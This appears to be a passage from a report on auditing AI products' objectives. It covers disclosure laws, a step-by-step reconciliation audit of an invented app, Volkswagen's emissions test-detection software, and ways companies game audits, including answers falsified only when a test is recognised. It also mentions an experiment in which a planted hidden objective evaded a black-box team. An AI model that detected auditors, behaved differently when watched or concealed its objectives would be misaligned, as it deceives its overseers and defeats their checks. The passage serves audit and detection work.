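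### Demands and disclosure laws in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 27 or Annex XI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and written answers when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Reward signals are not on that list, but a full set of documents about an incident like the GPT-4o update would probably include them.

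Deception law could also provide a way to test a company's public statements about its objectives. If the FTC questioned OpenAI's promise about advertisements in ChatGPT, for instance, it could ask for the metrics behind the company's launch decisions.

State laws tend to require other records. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but neither document has to list reward signals. Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act of 2024 came closer. As enacted, it requires platforms to describe product experiments on 1,000 or more users and publish certain results, which would amount to a partial register of experiments.

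### Who should be allowed to look

Companies keep these records closed mainly because competitors could copy a ranking formula or training recipe, and spammers could use a published rule to get round it. The DSA accepts that both reasons can be legitimate. It lets a platform ask a regulator to amend a researcher's request if access would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, though the platform must then propose another way to provide the data. Commission officials told reporters that they, too, keep their methods for testing TikTok secret so that platforms cannot game them.

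There is a real risk that people will use X's spam prompts and ranking weights to game the platform, but it is harder to see how a ChatGPT user could exploit the weight on a reward signal from a training run that has already ended. For records of that training, the worry about competitors is stronger than the worry about gaming.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss faults that they could find with access to a model's parameters. It argues that auditors also need "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documentation, training data and deployment details. The Anthropic experiment with a planted objective fits this argument, since the only team that failed was the one limited to sending messages. The TikTok case does not contradict it, because the investigators had internal documents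 as well as the feed.

A company can give an auditor deep access to its records while keeping them secret from the public. Both of the companies' reasons are much weaker as arguments against a confidential inspection, which Article 37 already provides for, than as arguments against publication. The drawback is that everyone else has to trust an auditor the company selected. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors as neglected alternatives. Authorities can also be too protective of company records. In May 2026 the European Ombudsman (2026) found maladministration in a case where the Commission had refused public access to a large social media platform's 2023 risk assessment.

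Readers who can't see the evidence at least need to know how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Most of the published tests of Article 27 would probably rank near the bottom, since they relied on documents and demonstrations that the platforms supplied.

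## How an auditor reconciles documents, configuration and behaviour

Most published DSA audits checked whether a platform's statements about its recommender were true. An auditor who also has configuration files and logs can reconcile them with those statements, comparing all three item by item and looking for an explanation of every difference. Reconciliation has to start both from the company's stated objectives and from the product's actual decisions.

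### Why the starting point matters

Financial auditors face the same problem when they check a company's debts. They can ask for the loan contract behind each debt on the company's list. If every contract turns up, the listed debts are real, but the company may still have left a loan off the list. To test whether the list is complete, the auditors have to start from independent evidence, such as bank statements, and look for interest payments that match nothing on the list.

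Financial auditors usually start from the company's list when checking assets and from outside evidence when checking debts, because a company that wants to look healthy is tempted to list assets it doesn't have and leave out debts it does have. A company may do both when it describes an AI product, claiming an admirable objective that has no effect on the product and omitting an embarrassing one that does.

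The second search, which traces evidence back to the public documentation, needs evidence collected independently of the documentation's list of signals. If engineers log only the listed signals, an auditor will find every logged signal in the documentation, even if the system also uses unlisted ones. Final scores, or feeds that volunteers saved on their own phones, are better starting points because an unlisted rule affects them whether or not anyone logged it.

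### The procedure, applied to an invented app

Suppose an auditor has to check Tern, an invented podcast app. Tern's feed ranks episodes by a weighted sum of predicted actions, and a chat assistant recommends episodes. The audit has six steps:

1. Fix the period and the versions under audit, and secure copies of the records.
2. List every objective the company has stated, including anything it says it does not optimise.
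3. Trace each entry into the code, the settings and the logs.
4. Start again from a random sample of decisions and from measured behaviour, and trace the findings back to the list.
5. Classify each difference.
6. Ask for an explanation that makes a testable prediction, or run an experiment.

The auditor chooses October as the period to examine. Tern changed its help page on 12 October and served three checkpoints of its assistant that month, so the auditor records which version of the page and which checkpoint were in use on each day. Otherwise, comparing an old help page with new code would produce differences that only reflect the mismatched dates. Bekavac and Mayer want X to make this step easier by keeping its published code in sync with production and marking which pipelines the product uses.

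The auditor takes seven entries from Tern's public statements. Tern says the feed favours episodes that a listener is likely to play and finish, and takes account of star ratings. It says the feed does not reward time spent in the app and treats all shows equally. It also says it trains the assistant to be accurate and helpful.

Beside each entry, the auditor writes down the quantity that Tern measures, because a name can mislead. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Muse, Meta's AI agent, which gets the explanation "safety blocklist" when it tries to open certain web addresses. The list includes the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

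For each entry, the auditor then checks whether the code exists, whether the running product calls it and whether it changes any result. The code for star ratings still exists, but nothing has called it since July. The configuration file sets the weight for finishing an episode to 4, but the logged scores fit a weight of 2.

That second difference can change the order of the feed. At the lower weight, an episode that many people start and abandon may rank above one that more people finish.

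Next, the auditor takes one episode from each of 30,000 randomly chosen feed requests and recomputes its score. Correcting the known difference in weight first helps, because otherwise almost every score would look anomalous and the rarer faults would be hard to see. When the weight is set to 2, 27,645 scores match. Of the rest, 1,500 come from an experiment arm in which predicted listening time earns extra points. The other 855 are too high by a factor of 1.3, and Tern's own studio made all of those episodes.

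The assistant has no scoring formula to recompute, so the auditor measures what it recommends. Shows with a celebrity host make up 15% of the shows that fit listeners' questions but 40% of the assistant's recommendations. Neither the prompts nor the training configuration mentions celebrities.

| Type of difference | Finding at Tern | Record that would settle it | Intervention that would settle it |
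|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated document | The help page lists star ratings, which the feed no longer uses | Code history showing when the product stopped calling that code | Change the ratings in copied requests and check that no score moves |
| Value overridden at runtime | Finishing has a weight of 4 on file and 2 in use | History of live settings, with dates and names | Score the same requests with each weight and compare with the log |
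| Experiment arm | For 5% of requests, listening time earns points | The experiment register's entry for that arm | Score the same requests under each arm |
| Learned proxy | The assistant favours celebrity hosts | Saved reward scores for training answers with and without celebrities | Change the reward signal and retrain a small model |
| Undisclosed rule | Tern's own episodes get 1.3 times their score | The code or settings that apply the factor, and who approved it | Change only the publisher's name on matched episodes |

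The five differences vary in seriousness. The outdated help page only needs an edit, while the factor of 1.3 contradicts Tern's statement that it treats all shows equally. The seriousness of the experiment arm depends on how long it lasts. It is a test if it ends after two weeks, but if it has run for two years, rewarding listening time is how the product works for one listener in 20.

### Testing the company's explanations

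A company will usually have an explanation for each difference, and the auditor should accept it only if it predicts something that turns out to be true. Suppose Tern says the factor of 1.3 makes up for the lack of listening history on new episodes. New episodes from other studios should then get the factor too, and Tern's old ones should not. If the sample contains 2,000 new episodes from other studios and none has the factor, the explanation is wrong.

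Changing one feature on matched inputs is the easiest experiment. The auditor copies a logged request, changes only the publisher's name and scores it again, so any change in score comes from the name. An unchanged score is harder to interpret. The test would expose a hand-written rule that uses the publisher's name, but it could miss a neural network that had learned to favour Tern's studio, because the network might recognise the studio's episodes by their hosts or length.

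To test a reward signal, engineers have to train another model, usually a small one because of the cost. Removing the helpfulness reward would give the other signals more influence, so if the preference for celebrities disappeared, that shift alone could be the reason. It would be better to keep the reward model and hide the hosts' names from it. Engels and Nanda's work on Gemini also suggests replacing a suspected cause instead of deleting it.

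The engineers should train several copies of the small model with the original reward and several with names hidden. If three trained with the original reward recommend celebrity-hosted shows 38%, 40% and 43% of the time, and three trained with names hidden do so 16%, 18% and 19% of the time, the reward is very probably the cause. If none of the six favours celebrities, the test is inconclusive, because the small model may be unable to learn what the full-sized one did.

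### How many decisions to sample

Suppose a hidden rule affects a share *p* of all decisions. The chance that *n* random decisions all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

An auditor who checks *n* randomly chosen decisions and finds no anomaly can say, with 95% confidence, that rules that produce such anomalies affect less than about 3/*n* of the model's decisions.

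| Share of decisions affected | Clean decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

A low rate can still matter. If a service makes a billion decisions a day, a rule that affects one in a million of them affects 1,000 a day, and those could all concern the same politician.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every affected decision in the sample. If the check catches only half of them, the sample has to be twice as large. No sample is large enough if the check can't detect the rule at all, for example when the bias is already in the predictions used to recompute the score.

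It also assumes that the decisions are independent. If a rule targets particular people, the relevant sample size is the number of people. An auditor might collect 100 decisions from each of 300 volunteers, or 30,000 in total. But if the rule applies to one user in 10,000, the chance that any of the 300 is affected is only 3%, however many decisions each one provides.

Auditors can check fewer decisions by looking where a rule is likely to apply. Suppose a rule affects one decision in 10,000, and every affected decision concerns political podcasts, which account for 1% of all decisions. Within that category the rule affects one decision in 100, so a sample of about 300 is enough. The auditor should still keep a random sample of all decisions, because a targeted search finds only the kinds of rule that somebody has thought of.

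All these figures describe the system only under the conditions in which the auditor sampled it. If Tern recognises the auditor's accounts and switches off the factor of 1.3 for them, 30,000 clean decisions are evidence only of how Tern treats auditors and place no limit on how often the rule affects everyone else.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen built diesel cars that behaved this way and sold them in the United States from 2009 to 2015. The case is useful to an auditor because the public record includes the company's admissions, the road tests and an analysis of the code.

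A manufacturer needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new car model. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with the Justice Department, the law required applicants to submit laboratory test results and to describe and justify every device that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response. An auditor of an AI model's objectives would want a similarly complete list.

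In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers could not design a diesel that would both meet the new US limits on nitrogen oxides and sell well, so they wrote software to recognise the official test. The car stands on rollers during the test and follows a published pattern of speeds. When the software detected this pattern, it kept the car within the limits. On the road, it weakened the emission controls, and emissions were sometimes 35 times the US standard.

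| Evidence | What it showed | What it missed on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Certification documents | How the emission controls worked, in detail | The software that recognised the test |
| Laboratory tests | Emissions within the limits | Emissions on the road |
| Road tests | Emissions up to about 40 times the limit | The cause |
| Code | How the software recognised a test | What the cars actually emitted |

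Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to road-test a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5. Volkswagen's staff learned in March 2014 that the two Volkswagens had emitted far more pollution on the road than in the laboratory.

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), working with the EPA, ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen's employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and offered repairs without mentioning the real cause. The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently during tests on rollers. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception on 3 September.

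The regulators got their answer without reading the code, because they had two measurements that could not both be typical of the car and could refuse certification until someone explained the difference. An auditor of an AI product without similar power may have to settle for an explanation like "driving patterns".

The larger 3-litre engine shows that a company's assurance means little without a test. In January 2015 CARB asked Audi, Volkswagen's subsidiary, to confirm that this engine did not have the same problem. Audi's staff said on 24 March that it did not, and CARB approved the 2016 models the next day. That autumn the regulators went beyond the standard test, and CARB (2015) wrote to Volkswagen on 2 November that it had used a new screening method to look for defeat devices on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg. The same day, the EPA charged Volkswagen with a second violation, which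 the company denied. Within three weeks, Audi admitted to three undisclosed devices in the engine.

### What the code added

Contag, Li and colleagues later found the mechanism in the engine control unit's software (*How They Did It*). They worked from copies of the software and internal documentation that car enthusiasts had traded online. The documentation described the switch in full but called it the "acoustic condition", so someone searching for "emissions test" would not have found it. The software compared the distance a car had covered since starting with the distances expected in known tests. Later versions also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel by more than 20 degrees, which is unnecessary when a car is tested on rollers.

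Contag and colleagues wrote a program to search for this kind of comparison and successfully ran it on 924 versions of the software. It found the mechanism in 406 of them, taking under two minutes per version on average. In 73 of the 406, the code was present but the settings disabled every test pattern. Bosch had apparently written the code, and the carmaker chose the settings. An auditor would have needed both the code and the settings to tell which cars cheated.

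The program finds only the type of device that its designers knew about. Contag and colleagues discovered by hand that the Fiat 500X worked differently. The car cleaned its nitrogen oxide trap less often after the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, when a standard test would normally be over. A search for test patterns would have missed this, but a long drive with emissions equipment on board would have had a good chance of exposing it.

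On 25 September 2015, the EPA warned manufacturers that it might test any vehicle under conditions drivers could reasonably expect in normal use, in addition to the standard cycles (EPA, 2015). Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

In the days before Volkswagen's admission, its lawyers were preparing an order to preserve documents, and some employees destroyed files before it took effect. For this reason, the first step of the procedure for Tern is to secure copies of the records, before the auditor asks any difficult questions.

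### Audits that a company can game

An online service can detect an audit more easily than a car can, because it receives every request along with the account that sent it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam advertisements it found. This made the library look cleaner to the regulators, although Meta had not paid for systematic checks on advertisers.

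Godinot and colleagues calculate how little a company has to change to pass a known test. Suppose a regulator checks whether a model approves two groups of people at similar rates, and sends 400 questions, half about each group. The fewest answers the company must falsify is

falsified answers = excess gap × size of the smaller group

If the real gap is one percentage point over the limit, that is 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers out of 400.

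To catch this, the regulator can include questions whose true answers it already knows, for instance because it asked them earlier through an ordinary account. With *k* such check questions, *m* falsified answers among *n*, and a probability *q* that the company fails to recognise a check question, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − *q* × *m* ÷ *n*)ᵏ

With two false answers in 400, even 50 check questions that the company never recognises would catch it only 22% of the time.

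As a defence, Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the real questions in a larger set. The company has to answer every question in the set and commit to its answers. The regulator then retrieves only the answers it wants, using a cryptographic method that hides its selection from the company. Because the company can no longer tell which two answers to falsify, it has to falsify enough of the whole set to be fairly sure of passing. The table shows the calculated results for models whose companies try to hide half of the gap, with 50 check questions and *q* at 0.8.

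| Data and groups compared | False answers needed, ordinary audit | False answers needed, hidden questions | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Predictions of reoffending, by gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

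The method works poorly on the hate speech data because the gap is tiny and the smaller group makes up only 8% of the set. Retrieving an answer is quick, taking under four seconds even from the largest database tested. But the company still knows the whole set. It could answer all of it with a fairer model than the one its customers get, and the regulator would detect this only if it had put check questions to the public product.

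The log design described earlier, in which the company commits to every trace before the auditor picks a sample, similarly protects an audit of objectives. The timing of questions can also help, since *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a platform can manipulate an audit more easily if it sees all the questions before answering any. The paper also proposes that auditors work out in advance which models they could reasonably expect for the task, and treat answers that fit none of them as a sign of manipulation. According to Godinot and colleagues, this works as long as the company doesn't know exactly what the auditor expects.

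*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists other ways to game an audit, such as offering a biased sample of data as evidence or giving fair-sounding explanations for unfair decisions. It also considers an auditor who colludes with the platform. Hiding the audit questions from the platform doesn't protect against collusion, because the auditor can reveal them.

Volkswagen's software also had a weakness that auditors can exploit. As Contag and colleagues explain, it stayed in test mode until something ruled out a test. An AI service with the same default would behave well towards anyone who might be an auditor, including some ordinary customers. In 2012 Volkswagen's engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system and caused parts to fail. Unexplained differences in how an AI product treats similar customers could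 likewise be a sign that it has a similar test mode.

The auditor can also look for a test mode directly by auditing the product twice, once openly and once through volunteers who already use it. At Tern, about 3% of episodes had the factor of 1.3. If the auditor's declared accounts show it in none of 1,000 episodes and the volunteers' feeds show it in 30 of 1,000, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. That difference would be a more serious finding than the factor itself.

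### Audits inside the company

Companies can also audit their own products before launch. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) sets out a framework for this called SMACTR, after its five stages: Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. Each stage requires its own documentation. The paper illustrates the framework by auditing two invented client projects at a fictional consulting firm that has adopted five principles, including transparency and privacy.

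An internal auditor can interview the engineers and read the design documents. Bekavac and Mayer compare their audit of X's code with SMACTR, and describe their list of dead ends as what SMACTR's mapping and collection stages produce without interviews or design documents. An internal auditor could have asked X's engineers for the missing ranking weights, or learned from them about an unwritten rule.

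However, SMACTR's example starts from the company's own principles. An audit that tests only those can miss whatever they leave out, just as an audit that checks only the listed debts can miss unlisted ones. Tern's internal auditors could confirm that the feed protects privacy and explains its recommendations, and never ask why Tern's own episodes do so well. They could fix this by adding the fourth step of the procedure and also starting from sampled decisions. An audit before launch can't cover later overrides and experiment arms, so somebody has to repeat the comparison while the product is running. The internal audit's documents would give an external auditor a much better starting list than a help page would.

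Getting the findings acted on is harder. In the autumn of 2006, before Volkswagen had sold any cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests, its engineers objected to the software and raised it with the head of engine development. He told them to go ahead and not to get caught. An internal audit that reports only to the managers responsible for a product can fail in the same way, so its findings should also go to someone independent of those managers, such as the board or a regulator.
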